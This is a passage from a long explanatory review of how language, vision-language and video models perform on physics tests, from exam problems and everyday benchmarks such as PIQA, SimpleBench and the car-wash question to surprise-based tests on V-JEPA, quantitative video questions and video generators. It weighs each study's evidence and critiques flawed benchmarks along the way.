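where v is the speed before the collision and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the two objects after it. Squaring the first equation and subtracting the second leaves 2v₁v₂ = 0, so one of the objects must end up at rest. It has to be the one that was moving, since it can't pass through the other.

The 13 open models in the main experiment often got such questions wrong. Each was scored on three types of real collision, and only 6 of the 39 scores were above 80 percent. Models would write that an elastic collision conserves kinetic energy and then fail to use that fact. Wheeler and colleagues had seen much the same thing in ChatGPT.

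Sreekumar and Boddeti then showed each model three example videos (two for GPT-4.1 mini), with questions and answers, before asking a new question. Under real physics, this raised several models' accuracy to nearly 100 percent. When the examples and the question followed false laws, most models did worse. In one false world, the moving object carries on at the same speed after the collision. GPT-4.1 mini got 5 percent of these questions right, compared with 74 percent for the real version.

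A few models did well even under false laws, but this was weak evidence of reasoning. When Sreekumar and Boddeti replaced the example videos with frames from unrelated videos, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87 percent of cases. The models had been following the wording of the example answers and did not need the videos. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results are better evidence of how a test can mislead than of what current models can do.

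### Would a physicist pass?

Sreekumar and Boddeti assume that people would easily adapt to unfamiliar physics after a few examples. Zhang compared the three models only with each other, so nobody knows how a physicist would score in Decay World. Studies of people give some reason to doubt that they would do well in a hurry. Potvin's teachers used the vacuum rule in air, and physicists who had to answer quickly drew curved paths for a ball leaving a spiral. In each case people used a familiar rule instead of the right one, as Gemini did with F = ma.

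A physicist with time and paper would probably work out F = mv. In Decay World, a physicist might well make the models' mistake on purpose and look for hidden energy draining away. When energy seemed to go missing in radioactive decay, Wolfgang Pauli correctly proposed in 1930 that an undetected particle was carrying it off. Holding on to a law that has never failed is usually good physics, so refusing to accept made-up laws is weak evidence that someone doesn't understand the real ones.

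It is harder to excuse a model that writes down the decay rule correctly and then calculates with a different one. A student would lose marks for that whatever the rule was. But students also do this. Of those who had answered all the third-law questions on the Force Concept Inventory correctly, one in three could not apply the law to an unfamiliar problem. Teachers usually conclude that such students partly understand the law.

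In an American Physical Society abstract, West asked whether anyone would believe that students truly understand physics if we judged them as we judge AI systems. We can also apply the standard we use for students to AI systems. A student who scored 97 percent on a new test, and whose only errors came from misreading the drawings, would get credit for understanding the material. Gemini 3 Flash had the same result and cannot have earned its score by remembering the questions, so there is a strong case for giving it the same credit for the physics on that test.

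Success on unfamiliar tests is more informative than failure. GPT-5.5 worked out the rules of a world where F = mv in all five attempts and predicted new cases from them, which it could not have done by reciting answers. The models did recall the laws, methods and typical problems of physics, as any student has to, and they went wrong most often when something in a question resembled a more familiar one. Giving physics graduates Zhang's three worlds, with the same list of banned words, could settle whether this makes the models worse than people at setting aside a familiar law.

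## How well do language models handle everyday physical questions that no exam asks?

School exams don't ask whether ice melts in a hot frying pan, but since 2019 several research groups have written tests of such knowledge for language models, much as Davis proposed with SQUABU. The best-known tests use only text.

### Tests made of text

For *PIQA* (2019), Bisk, Zellers and colleagues showed paid annotators projects from Instructables, a do-it-yourself website, and had them write a practical goal, a solution that works and a similar one that doesn't. One goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white using a plastic bottle. The right solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go, so that the bottle springs back and sucks the yolk in. The wrong one is to keep pushing. In about 60 percent of the questions, the two solutions differ by only a word or two.

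On everyday physical questions with two possible solutions, people got 95 percent right and the best of three early language models got 77 percent, while guessing would get 50 percent. That model did little better than guessing when the solutions differed only in a word such as "top" or "before". Bisk and colleagues blamed the text that models learn from, because people rarely write down that a toothpick makes a bad eyeshadow brush.

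Some of the questions are faulty. The researchers reviewed the models' mistakes and found that some answers marked wrong were right. For other questions, both solutions would work, but only the more convenient one is marked correct. For example, one could set the clocks in a house by stationing somebody at a sundial to shout out the time, but the keyed answer is to buy digital clocks. The human score is a majority vote among annotators who had passed a qualifying test, so a typical person would probably score lower.

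In *PROST*, Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues (2021) generated 18,736 questions by putting the names of objects into 14 templates. For example, if someone drops a glass, a pillow, a coin and a pen from a balcony, which is most likely to break? Models trained only on general text averaged between 24 and 33 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. One model was right 52 percent of the time when the text listed the correct object first, but 2 percent of the time when it listed it third. The researchers called the test trivial for people but did not measure how people score on it. Nine people did check the objects, and they agreed completely on their order by weight and size, and 94.6 percent of the time on properties such as whether they break.

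One PROST template quietly assumes textbook conditions. Four objects moving at the same speed each hit a resting hockey puck, and the model must say which one sends the puck furthest. If an object of mass M and speed v hits a puck of mass m, the puck leaves at

(1 + e)Mv / (M + m)

where e runs from 0 for objects that don't bounce apart at all to 1 for a perfect bounce. The template tests knowledge of weight, so a microwave oven should beat a brick. But both are so much heavier than a puck that M/(M + m) is about 0.99 for the oven and 0.94 for the brick. If the brick has an e of 0.5 and the oven's thin casing dents and has an e of 0.3, the brick sends the puck off at 1.40v and the oven at 1.28v.

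For *NEWTON*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to rate more than 700 household objects for properties such as stiffness and brittleness. They kept the ratings on which at least three-quarters of the workers agreed, and built 160,000 questions from them. One template is for questions about which of four objects should go at the bottom of a backpack. The right choice is the one that is stiff and hard to break. On questions about the properties themselves, GPT-4 was right 50 percent of the time and people 84 percent.

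Another NEWTON template describes a robot that sorts objects by tossing them into bins, and asks which object to remove. The printed answer is an object that is springy and hard to break, which is the one object that would survive the tossing. This may be a misprint, but one such error in a template can spoil thousands of questions.

SimpleBench, which first appeared in 2024, has 213 questions with six options each, many of them deliberate tricks. One of the ten examples in its *Try Yourself* asks how many whole ice cubes are in a frying pan at the end of the third minute. Beth puts in four at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth, an average of five a minute while the pan is frying an egg. Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions* gives the answer as 0, because the cubes have probably melted,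 although the average means that Beth put in 20 cubes, 11 of them in the third minute.

The answer key is safe because the question asks about "whole" ice cubes. Melting eleven 25-gram cubes takes about 92 kilojoules, roughly what a strong burner delivers to a pan in a minute, so slivers of ice could still be floating around the egg.

On SimpleBench, GPT-4o scored 17.8 percent, barely better than guessing, and o1-preview scored 41.7 percent. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports a human average of 83.7 percent. Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4 percent by November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 81.9 percent. *SimpleBench* (2026), the software company Tabbit's summary of the leaderboard on 8 September 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5 percent.

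These two models therefore match people on the test, but their scores don't show that they do better. The human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so chance alone could move it by about five points either way.

In 2026, six openly available language models averaged 81 percent on nine physical tasks, two of them adapted from PROST and NEWTON. Such scores count against two earlier arguments that text couldn't teach models this much. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues expected even a lot more text to bring only marginal gains on questions like theirs, because people don't learn physical reasoning by reading. An article in Freethink explained models' failures on SimpleBench by arguing that they model language rather than reality.

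### Walking to the car wash

A well-known riddle asks which weighs more, a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of bricks. If someone changes it to two kilograms of feathers, a model that has learned the riddle may still answer that they weigh the same. One of SimpleBench's example questions alters a familiar puzzle in this way. In the usual version, one sister always lies and the other always tells the truth, and the solver must find one question that reveals the right path. In SimpleBench's version both sisters lie, so the solver can ask either one for the way and take the other path.

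The most closely studied question of this kind came from a Mastodon user, who wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked on 15 February 2026 whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. A software company then tried the question on 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time.

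Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how distance affects the answer. They took seven open models, whose internal probabilities anyone can read, and calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

for distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A positive s means that the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. A model that had grasped that the car must come along would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, all seven models' preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips. The car wash only lowered the whole curve, by between 2 and 10 units.

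For six of the models this was too little to change the answer at short range, and they switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, always chose driving to the car wash, but mainly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Its s for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only 0.9, and the car wash lowers this by about 2.5, to −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of driving. The same model came last of 14 on a broader test of 142 questions with an unstated condition.

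A model can therefore answer "drive" without having thought about the car. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or two. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. The change removes the hidden condition and reverses the sensible choice, just as it makes sense to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card. They then calculated each model's selectivity:

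S = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often the model chooses the action that the hidden condition requires when the condition applies, and p(R) is how often it chooses that action when the condition has been removed. A model that always chooses "drive" gets p(A) = 1 but S = 0.

| | Condition applies, p(A) | Condition removed, p(R) | Selectivity, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
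| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on the questions where the condition applies, but it also applied the condition in 18 percent of the cases where it didn't hold. The comparison somewhat favors people, because Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which their human raters largely agreed.

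Each of the ten models in this experiment either did worst on questions that depended on noticing that an object has to be at the destination, or scored at the ceiling on every kind of question. When someone needed new tyres from a shop across the street, the models recommended driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. The requests included extra numbers to encourage the models to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and declining 54.8 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5 percent of the time and MiniMax-M2.7 only 8.8 percent. Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote the requests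 until a strong model failed on them.

These experiments tested models released up to about April 2026. Newer models' scores on SimpleBench suggest that they get such questions wrong less often. A correct answer to the original car-wash question no longer proves much, because thousands of people have discussed it online, so the gift-card version is a better check.

### Would a model forget about the air?

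Exam problems leave out air and friction so often that a model trained on them might do the same when someone asks about a real fall. None of the tests above checks for this. Potvin and colleagues' task, in which objects fall on Earth or on the Moon, would work well for models too, with a few changes.

Suppose a model is asked two questions about which of two objects lands first after a 300-metre fall. In the first, the objects are a tennis ball and a solid steel ball of the same size. In the second, they are a 620-gram basketball and a 100-gram steel ball about 3 centimetres across.

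| Objects and place | Correct answer | Answer if everything falls together | Answer if heavier things fall faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball and steel ball, Earth | Steel ball, by about 6 seconds | Together | Steel ball |
| Tennis ball and steel ball, Moon | Together, after 19 seconds | Together | Steel ball |
| Basketball and small steel ball, Earth | Small steel ball, by almost 7 seconds | Together | Basketball |
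| Basketball and small steel ball, Moon | Together, after 19 seconds | Together | Basketball |

The basketball is needed because a model that always answers that heavier things fall faster would be right about the tennis ball on Earth. The Moon questions would identify a model that mentions air resistance whatever the situation.

Each question should come in three wordings: a bare one, one in which the person explains that they are about to drop the objects and need to know when to clear the ground, and one that tells the model to take the air into account. If a model ignores the air only in the bare question, it has probably treated that question as an exercise. If it is right only when told to consider the air, it can do the physics but failed to recognize that air mattered. A model that is wrong even then would lack the knowledge. Potvin's participants provide a human comparison.

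### Does physical reasoning have its own part of the model?

If a model handles everyday physics with parts that it doesn't use for arithmetic, it may be good at one without being good at the other. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in the six open models that averaged 81 percent on physical tasks. The models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

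They used 46 tasks in four groups: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), social reasoning and physical reasoning. Every question had a twin with a small change that reversed the answer. For example, a calm lake reflects sunlight and ploughed earth absorbs it. For each neuron, one of the small computing units inside a model, they estimated its importance to a task as

(z₁ − z₂) × g

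where z₁ and z₂ are the neuron's activity on the question and on its twin, and g is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that activity. A neuron scores highly if it responds to the change and the answer depends on it.

The researchers then compared the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task. The overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same group and 3.0 percent for tasks in different groups. Because this only estimates what the neurons do, the researchers also intervened directly, replacing the activity of a task's top neurons with their activity on the twin questions. Doing this for a physical task lowered accuracy by an average of 16.0 points on the other physical tasks and 4.1 points on tasks from other groups.

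Shared vocabulary might explain some of this, since questions about physics mention objects and questions about people mention feelings. But GPT-2, an older model, represents the meanings of such words and still can't solve the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other, so the grouping seems to depend on being able to solve the problems.

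The separation is a matter of degree. Interfering with language neurons damaged language tasks 44 times as much as other tasks, while the ratio for physics was about 4. Even two physical tasks had mostly different top neurons. A shared set of neurons could also hold facts about materials rather than simulate the world in the way some psychologists propose that people do.

The experiment also doesn't explain the car-wash mistake, because Han and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions. They included no exam physics either, so their results don't show whether a model that solves a problem with F = ma uses its "physical" neurons, its "formal" ones or both. Running the same analysis on matched pairs of textbook and everyday questions about falling would test this.

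### Missing knowledge or a misread question

A model might give a foolish answer because it lacks the relevant fact or because it misinterprets what the person wants. The 2021 models probably lacked the facts, since they scored close to chance even on questions as simple as which dropped object would break.

Misreading is a more plausible explanation for the ice-cube question. The question is worded like an exercise in averages, and many people would answer 20 for the same reason that French schoolchildren calculated the captain's age. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reports that the benchmark's instructions tell the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer", which weakens this explanation. The instruction may also make the models look better than they would in an ordinary conversation.

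But it is hard to see how misreading the person's intent explains the advice to walk to the car wash. The person says they want to wash their car, and walking there without it doesn't achieve that on any reading. If the car were already there, driving it there wouldn't be an option.

The models do seem to have the knowledge. In Li's experiment, mentioning the car wash moved every model towards driving, though usually not far enough. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to the February experiment, gives stronger evidence. Given only a structured prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 attempts. The paper also tested that prompt inside each of two longer sets of instructions, of the kind that companies give their chatbots, and the model was then right in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The model's knowledge of cars was the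 same in all three conditions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the failures.

So a third explanation is that the model has the fact but gives more weight to a more prominent detail, such as the short distance. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* describes a similar weakness, in which models stick to learned patterns when the situation calls for something else, and cites work that traces this to training on predicting the next word. People do it too, such as the children in DeFranco and Curcio's study who gave an unrealistic number of buses.

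Wu and colleagues also conclude that their models had the knowledge and failed to use it, but their evidence covers only some of the failures. They took cases in which four models had mentioned that a request was impossible but gone along with it anyway, and asked again without the misleading details. The models then gave a sound answer more than 90 percent of the time, which is unsurprising because they had already identified the problem the first time. The researchers didn't repeat the test for cases in which a model never mentioned a problem, so some of those failures may come from missing knowledge.

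Reminders should help if models know the relevant physics but fail to use it, but the evidence that they help is weak. Telling models to check first whether a task is feasible raised their scores on Wu's test, but every request in that test was impossible, so a model that simply rejected more requests of any kind would also have improved. Li and colleagues used their paired questions to test three general reminders on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly helped, and it raised selectivity by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering made it slightly worse, because it found conditions that weren't there.

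## Can models that answer physics questions also judge and predict physical events they see?

A model that does well on written physics questions can't necessarily judge or predict events it sees. Someone who reads that a glass has fallen from a balcony is told that there is a glass and that it fell, but someone watching the fall has to find the glass, follow it and expect it to keep falling when a railing hides it. One way to test whether a model can do this comes from research on infants, who can't answer questions.

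### From infants' looking times to a surprise score

Psychologists study what infants expect by measuring how long they look. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, an infant sees two events that are nearly the same, except that one is impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out the other side or never comes out. If infants look longer when the ball vanishes, psychologists conclude that the infants expected it to go on existing. But an infant may also look longer at whichever event is more interesting. Experimenters therefore show ordinary versions first, until the infant is used to them, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

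Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this method to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. V-JEPA had learned only to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos, such as cooking tutorials. Its encoder turns each piece of video into a list of numbers that summarises the content, and another part of the model predicts these numbers, rather than the pixels, for the hidden pieces.

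To test the model, the researchers give it the first few frames of a clip and let it predict the numbers for the frames that follow. They then run the encoder on the real frames and add up the differences:

surprise = |p₁ − a₁| + |p₂ − a₂| + |p₃ − a₃| + …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the predicted numbers, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the actual ones. If the model predicts 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the real frames give 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the surprise is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.4. The researchers average this over the whole clip. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the score for a pair of clips as

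S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

where E is the average error. The model gets the pair right if S is above zero, so guessing gives 50 percent.

"Surprise" here means prediction error, which also rises for other reasons, such as a new object entering the picture. Researchers compare clips that differ only in the impossible event so that these other sources of error cancel out. The remaining difference is small. On the IntPhys test, V-JEPA's average error was about 0.57 for clips in which an object impossibly appeared or vanished and 0.56 for the matching possible clips.

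### Near-perfect on one test, near chance on the next

V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98 percent of the pairs on IntPhys, which uses simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66 percent on GRASP, which is also computer-generated, and 62 percent on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes. The researchers also asked two models that answer in words, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, which clip was impossible, and both did little better than guessing. A V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of different videos still scored above 70 percent on every property that IntPhys covers. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a model can come to understand intuitive physics by watching, without the inborn knowledge of objects that some psychologists attribute to infants.

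The conclusion is broader than the results. The researchers acknowledged that V-JEPA was close to chance on collisions and on whether solid objects can pass through each other. They also chose the number of opening frames that gave the model its best score for each property, because they wanted to measure its best performance.

Four months later, a Meta team that included three of the same people published a harder test. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made 1,416 realistic clips with a video-game engine, many of them with a moving camera. Each scene has four clips. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle in its way, and either changes course or carries straight on. Carrying on is possible only without the obstacle, and changing course only with it, so a model can't do well by treating one kind of motion as suspicious. These are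 the percentages correct on the two tests:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | – | 96.4 |

The gap between people and models is large, though the table overstates how well a typical person does. The human figure is a majority vote among three raters, and three people who are each right 89 percent of the time would reach 96 percent by voting if their errors were independent. The table also overstates typical model performance, because the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result.

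Researchers have since got better results from such models by using probes, small classifiers that learn to read a model's internal activity. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), probes on V-JEPA 2 could distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys clips about 85 to 95 percent of the time. On IntPhys 2, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports only 55 to 68 percent, for probes on video generators as well as on models like V-JEPA.

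*GEOPHYS* (2026) reports that a combination of several vision models scored 93.3 percent on IntPhys 2. The procedure added models one at a time, choosing whichever helped most, which inflates the score if the choices were made on the clips used for scoring. The combination also compared the two clips in each pair, while people had the harder task of judging one clip at a time. Even so, the result suggests that several vision models together already contain much of the information needed to solve IntPhys 2.

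### What else raises the error

An object that vanishes or jumps breaks the laws of physics, but it also makes an unusual pattern of movement on the screen. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, a conference abstract from MIT, tried to separate the two by flipping and reversing clips from GRASP and IntPhys. Mirroring a clip left to right leaves the physics intact, while turning it upside down or playing it backwards can make things fall upwards without changing the amount of movement. On the GRASP clips, V-JEPA's error rose for the upside-down and reversed versions but not for the mirrored ones, as expected if the model has learned about gravity. On the IntPhys clips, the error rose only for the mirrored versions.

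Physics doesn't easily explain the rise for mirrored clips, because a mirrored ball obeys the same laws. The lack of a rise for reversed clips is less of a problem, since a ball rolling steadily along a floor looks just as possible played backwards.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) designed a cleaner test in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. A ball falls towards a platform that is either solid or has an opening. The ball then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling.

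| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether or not there was anything to stop it. The model therefore seemed to detect the impossible event over the opening, but on the solid platform its error was higher for the possible event. A sudden stop is probably just harder to predict than a continued fall.

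Using the surprise score to judge a single clip requires a threshold of error above which the clip counts as impossible. Hristov and colleagues set this threshold using separate clips. With it, the score wrongly flagged about 69 percent of the possible clips, including every clip of a ball landing on a solid platform. In another experiment, with a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, they replaced moving clips with a single repeated frame. The error usually went up, even though nothing happens in a still clip.

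Averaging the error over the whole picture can also mislead, because the impossible event may take up only a small part of it. Xu and Cai tested a V-JEPA model that was learning from videos from head cameras worn by young children. They measured the error only where and when the two clips of a pair differ, and compared this local score with the whole-picture score. The two scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. On 19 of these, only the whole-picture score was right, so its correct answer came from something elsewhere in the scene. But the model was early in training, and its whole-picture score was right on only 66 of the 150 pairs, which is worse than guessing. Some of the disagreement is therefore noise, and by the end of training the two scores agreed on about 89 percent of pairs.

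Training a model on the kind of video a child sees may not improve its score on IntPhys 2. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It scored 50 percent on IntPhys 2, while a V-JEPA 2 model trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video scored 52 percent. They suggest that vision alone may not be enough, and that a model may need to connect what it sees with its own actions, as a child does.

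This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because none of the models had any information about actions. The 472 hours amount to only about 40 days of a child's life, at 12 waking hours a day. All four models in the comparison scored between 50 and 54 percent, so the test is too hard for them and their scores reveal little about which videos teach best.

### Questions about what is in the video

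Vision-language models can answer in words, so researchers can ask them about more than whether an event is possible. *NewtPhys* placed simulated objects in real scenes, made them fall and collide, and then generated about 141,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. In most of the model families tested, the largest models scored around 25 to 35 percent, where guessing would give 25. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 did best, but had the same strengths and weaknesses as the rest. Models identified materials correctly 43 percent of the time, but estimated properties such as density correctly only 24 to 34 percent of the time.

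The researchers also masked the object that each question was about, and 12 of the 31 models then scored higher. If the models had been using the picture, nearly all of them should have scored lower. A model can give a sensible answer about the mass of a board game without the picture, using what it has learned from text. But the test has no human scores, and few people could estimate the stiffness of a toy from a video, so a low score doesn't show that a model lacks everyday physical sense.

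Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsMind*, chose simpler physics, with questions about centres of mass, levers and the law of inertia. A lever balances when

m₁d₁ = m₂d₂

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses on the two sides and d₁ and d₂ are their distances from the pivot. Models scored between about 25 and 85 percent. GPT-5 got 70 percent on centres of mass, 76 percent on levers (the paper's text says 70) and 78 percent on inertia. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini did better on inertia, with 85 percent, but got only 53 and 57 percent on the other topics. The scores rise in steps of about five points, so there were probably only about 20 questions of each type, and a gap of ten points between two models could easily be chance.

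Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuantiPhy*, asked for numbers instead of choices. Their test has 3,355 questions about 569 short videos. The model receives one real measurement and has to work out another. Suppose that a billiard ball is 5.7 centimetres wide and covers 20 pixels of the picture. Each pixel then stands for

5.7 / 20 = 0.285 centimetres

If the ball crosses 400 pixels in a second, it is moving at 114 centimetres per second. The scoring gives partial credit, so an answer 25 percent too high or too low earns 70 points out of 100.

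People averaged 55.6 points and the best model, ChatGPT-5.1, got 53.1. By that standard, the headline of Stanford HAI's article about the study, *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026), applies to people too. The researchers argue that models should do much better than people, because a program could measure the pixels exactly, whereas people have to judge by eye.

Two further experiments used 161 of the questions. One removed the video, and the other kept it but multiplied the given measurement by a number between 0.001 and 700. If the stated width of the billiard ball is ten times as large, the calculated speed should be ten times as high.

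| Model | Video and true measurement | Measurement only | Video and altered measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

ChatGPT-5 scored higher without the video than with it. The other models scored lower without it, but still did well considering they couldn't see what they were measuring. The researchers conclude that the models mostly guess from memorized information about typical sizes and speeds. That conclusion is slightly too strong for the two best models, which each scored about 15 points higher with the video.

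The altered measurements are the stronger evidence, though the paper overstates how much they lowered scores. Its text says that most models' scores fell by 80 percent and the strongest model's by 70 percent, but its figures show falls of 73 percent for ChatGPT-5.1, 51 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 percent for Grok 4.1. In one question, the researchers told models to assume that a car was 6,000 metres long and asked how wide it was. A model that gives the width of an ordinary car has relied on memory and ignored the instruction. A person might suspect a typing error and give the same answer, but the study cannot show whether people would, because its human participants answered only the ordinary questions.

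### Failures of seeing and failures of physics

A model can get a question about a video wrong because it missed an object or because it misjudged what the object would do. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, using Physion and Physion++, two sets of computer-generated videos. In one video, a cone moves towards a wall with a hole in it, and the model has to say whether the cone will reach its goal on the other side.

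The researchers added five smaller questions to each video. Three checked whether the model had seen the moving object, the goal and anything else that mattered, such as the hole. The other two tested physics by asking where the object would go and how the objects related to each other. Most of the six models tested at that time did better on the questions about seeing than on those about physics.

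But GPT-4o was hardly more accurate on the main question when it had passed all three checks on seeing (56.0 percent) than when it had failed at least one (54.4 percent). It got all five smaller questions right in only 21 percent of the cases where it answered the main question correctly. Passing the physics checks made more difference for o1, which answered the main question correctly 60 percent of the time when it passed them and 49 percent when it did not.

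Bagdonaviciute and Vineet suspect that the models take shortcuts. Guessing is a simpler explanation, because the main question has only two possible answers and most of the models got it right about half the time. Either way, many of the correct answers are false positives. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The newer models that took the Trento concept test mostly misread the drawings but got the physics right, so seeing may now be the weaker point. However, hand-drawn scenes and simulated videos are too different for a firm comparison.

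### Generating what happens next

A video generator's predictions are visible in the video it produces. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, by Motamed, Culp and colleagues, tests these predictions with Physics-IQ, a set of 66 filmed scenes. The generator receives up to three seconds of a scene, or a single frame, and produces the next five seconds. In one scene, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, so only the dominoes on one side of it should fall.

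The researchers compare the result with what really happened, partly by measuring how well the areas of movement overlap:

overlap = area that moves in both videos / area that moves in either

They combine this with measures of when things move, how much they move and how closely the pixels match. They filmed every scene twice because even real dominoes never fall exactly the same way. A generator scores 100 if its video is as close to the real one as the two real takes are to each other.

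The best of eight systems, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8 and OpenAI's Sora 10.0. When people had to choose the more physically plausible of a real clip and a generated one, they chose the generated clip in 3 of 200 comparisons.

Sora's videos were also the most realistic. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to pick out the generated video from each pair, it was right 56 percent of the time for Sora and 77 percent for VideoPoet. Across the eight systems, the correlation between realism and physical accuracy was −0.46, which was not statistically significant. Motamed and colleagues conclude that a realistic video is not evidence of physical understanding.

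This result depends heavily on Sora, and without it the correlation is about +0.2. Sora also lost points for cutting to a different camera angle, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than a physics mistake. With only eight systems, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant, so realism and accuracy could be moderately related without the study detecting it. The individual examples are more persuasive. In Runway Gen 3's lifelike video of a burning match entering water, a candle appeared from nowhere and lit up.

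These eight systems all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well the video generators of late 2026 predict events. Mak and colleagues tested another set of generators for their January 2026 paper, and these still often got a lever's final position wrong and ignored inertia.

### Learning by building towers

If a model has to act in order to learn physics, as Su and colleagues suggest, letting it experiment should help. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tried this with a small open model, Qwen3-VL, and pictures of block towers. Some copies of the model learned by trial and error. They said how far to move a misplaced block and received a reward that depended on the resulting tower. If the tower stood, the reward was

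20e^(−d²)

where d is the distance between the block and the best position. A perfect placement earned 20 points, and one that was a unit away earned about 7. Other copies learned from examples of correct answers.

With both methods, the copies got nearly perfect scores on most of the tasks they had practised. The researchers then gave them related tasks. Copies that had learned to move the top block of a tower were asked whether a tower would stand, which depends on how far the top block sticks out. The trial-and-error copy was right 79 percent of the time and the other copy 62 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Copies that had learned to move a block lying beside the tower got 50 and 60 percent on the same question.

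Trial and error did better in one case, but not consistently. One copy trained this way to move a block both sideways and upwards kept giving two numbers when a new task called for one, and averaged 5.4 points out of 20. The copy that learned the same movements from examples averaged 19.3. Probes could read a tower's stability from the models' internal activity, so the models had information that they didn't use in their answers.

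The model's interaction was very limited. It gave a number or two, received a score and never saw the tower fall, whereas a child who builds with blocks sees, hears and feels what happens. The result is evidence against a quick fix, but it has little bearing on the idea that children learn physics by handling things.

### How far models reverse the human pattern

People often predict events well but explain them badly. Students in the pendulum experiment moved a bucket to the right place to catch the ball but later drew its path wrongly, and Cooke and Breedin's participants gave faulty explanations for many of their correct choices. Some models seem to explain physics well but predict events badly. Vision-language models wrote that an elastic collision conserves energy and then predicted the outcome wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash could surely have explained that objects don't vanish when something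 hides them, but on the IntPhys 2 clips, which people found easy, it was right only 56 percent of the time.

The contrast is less clear-cut because it combines results from different systems. V-JEPA predicts but can't explain, so it can't show either pattern, and no single study tested the same model on both the IntPhys 2 clips and a written physics exam. People don't always predict well either. About half of those who tried to drop a ball on a target while walking let go too late, and people were hardly better than ChatGPT-5.1 at estimating speeds and sizes from video.

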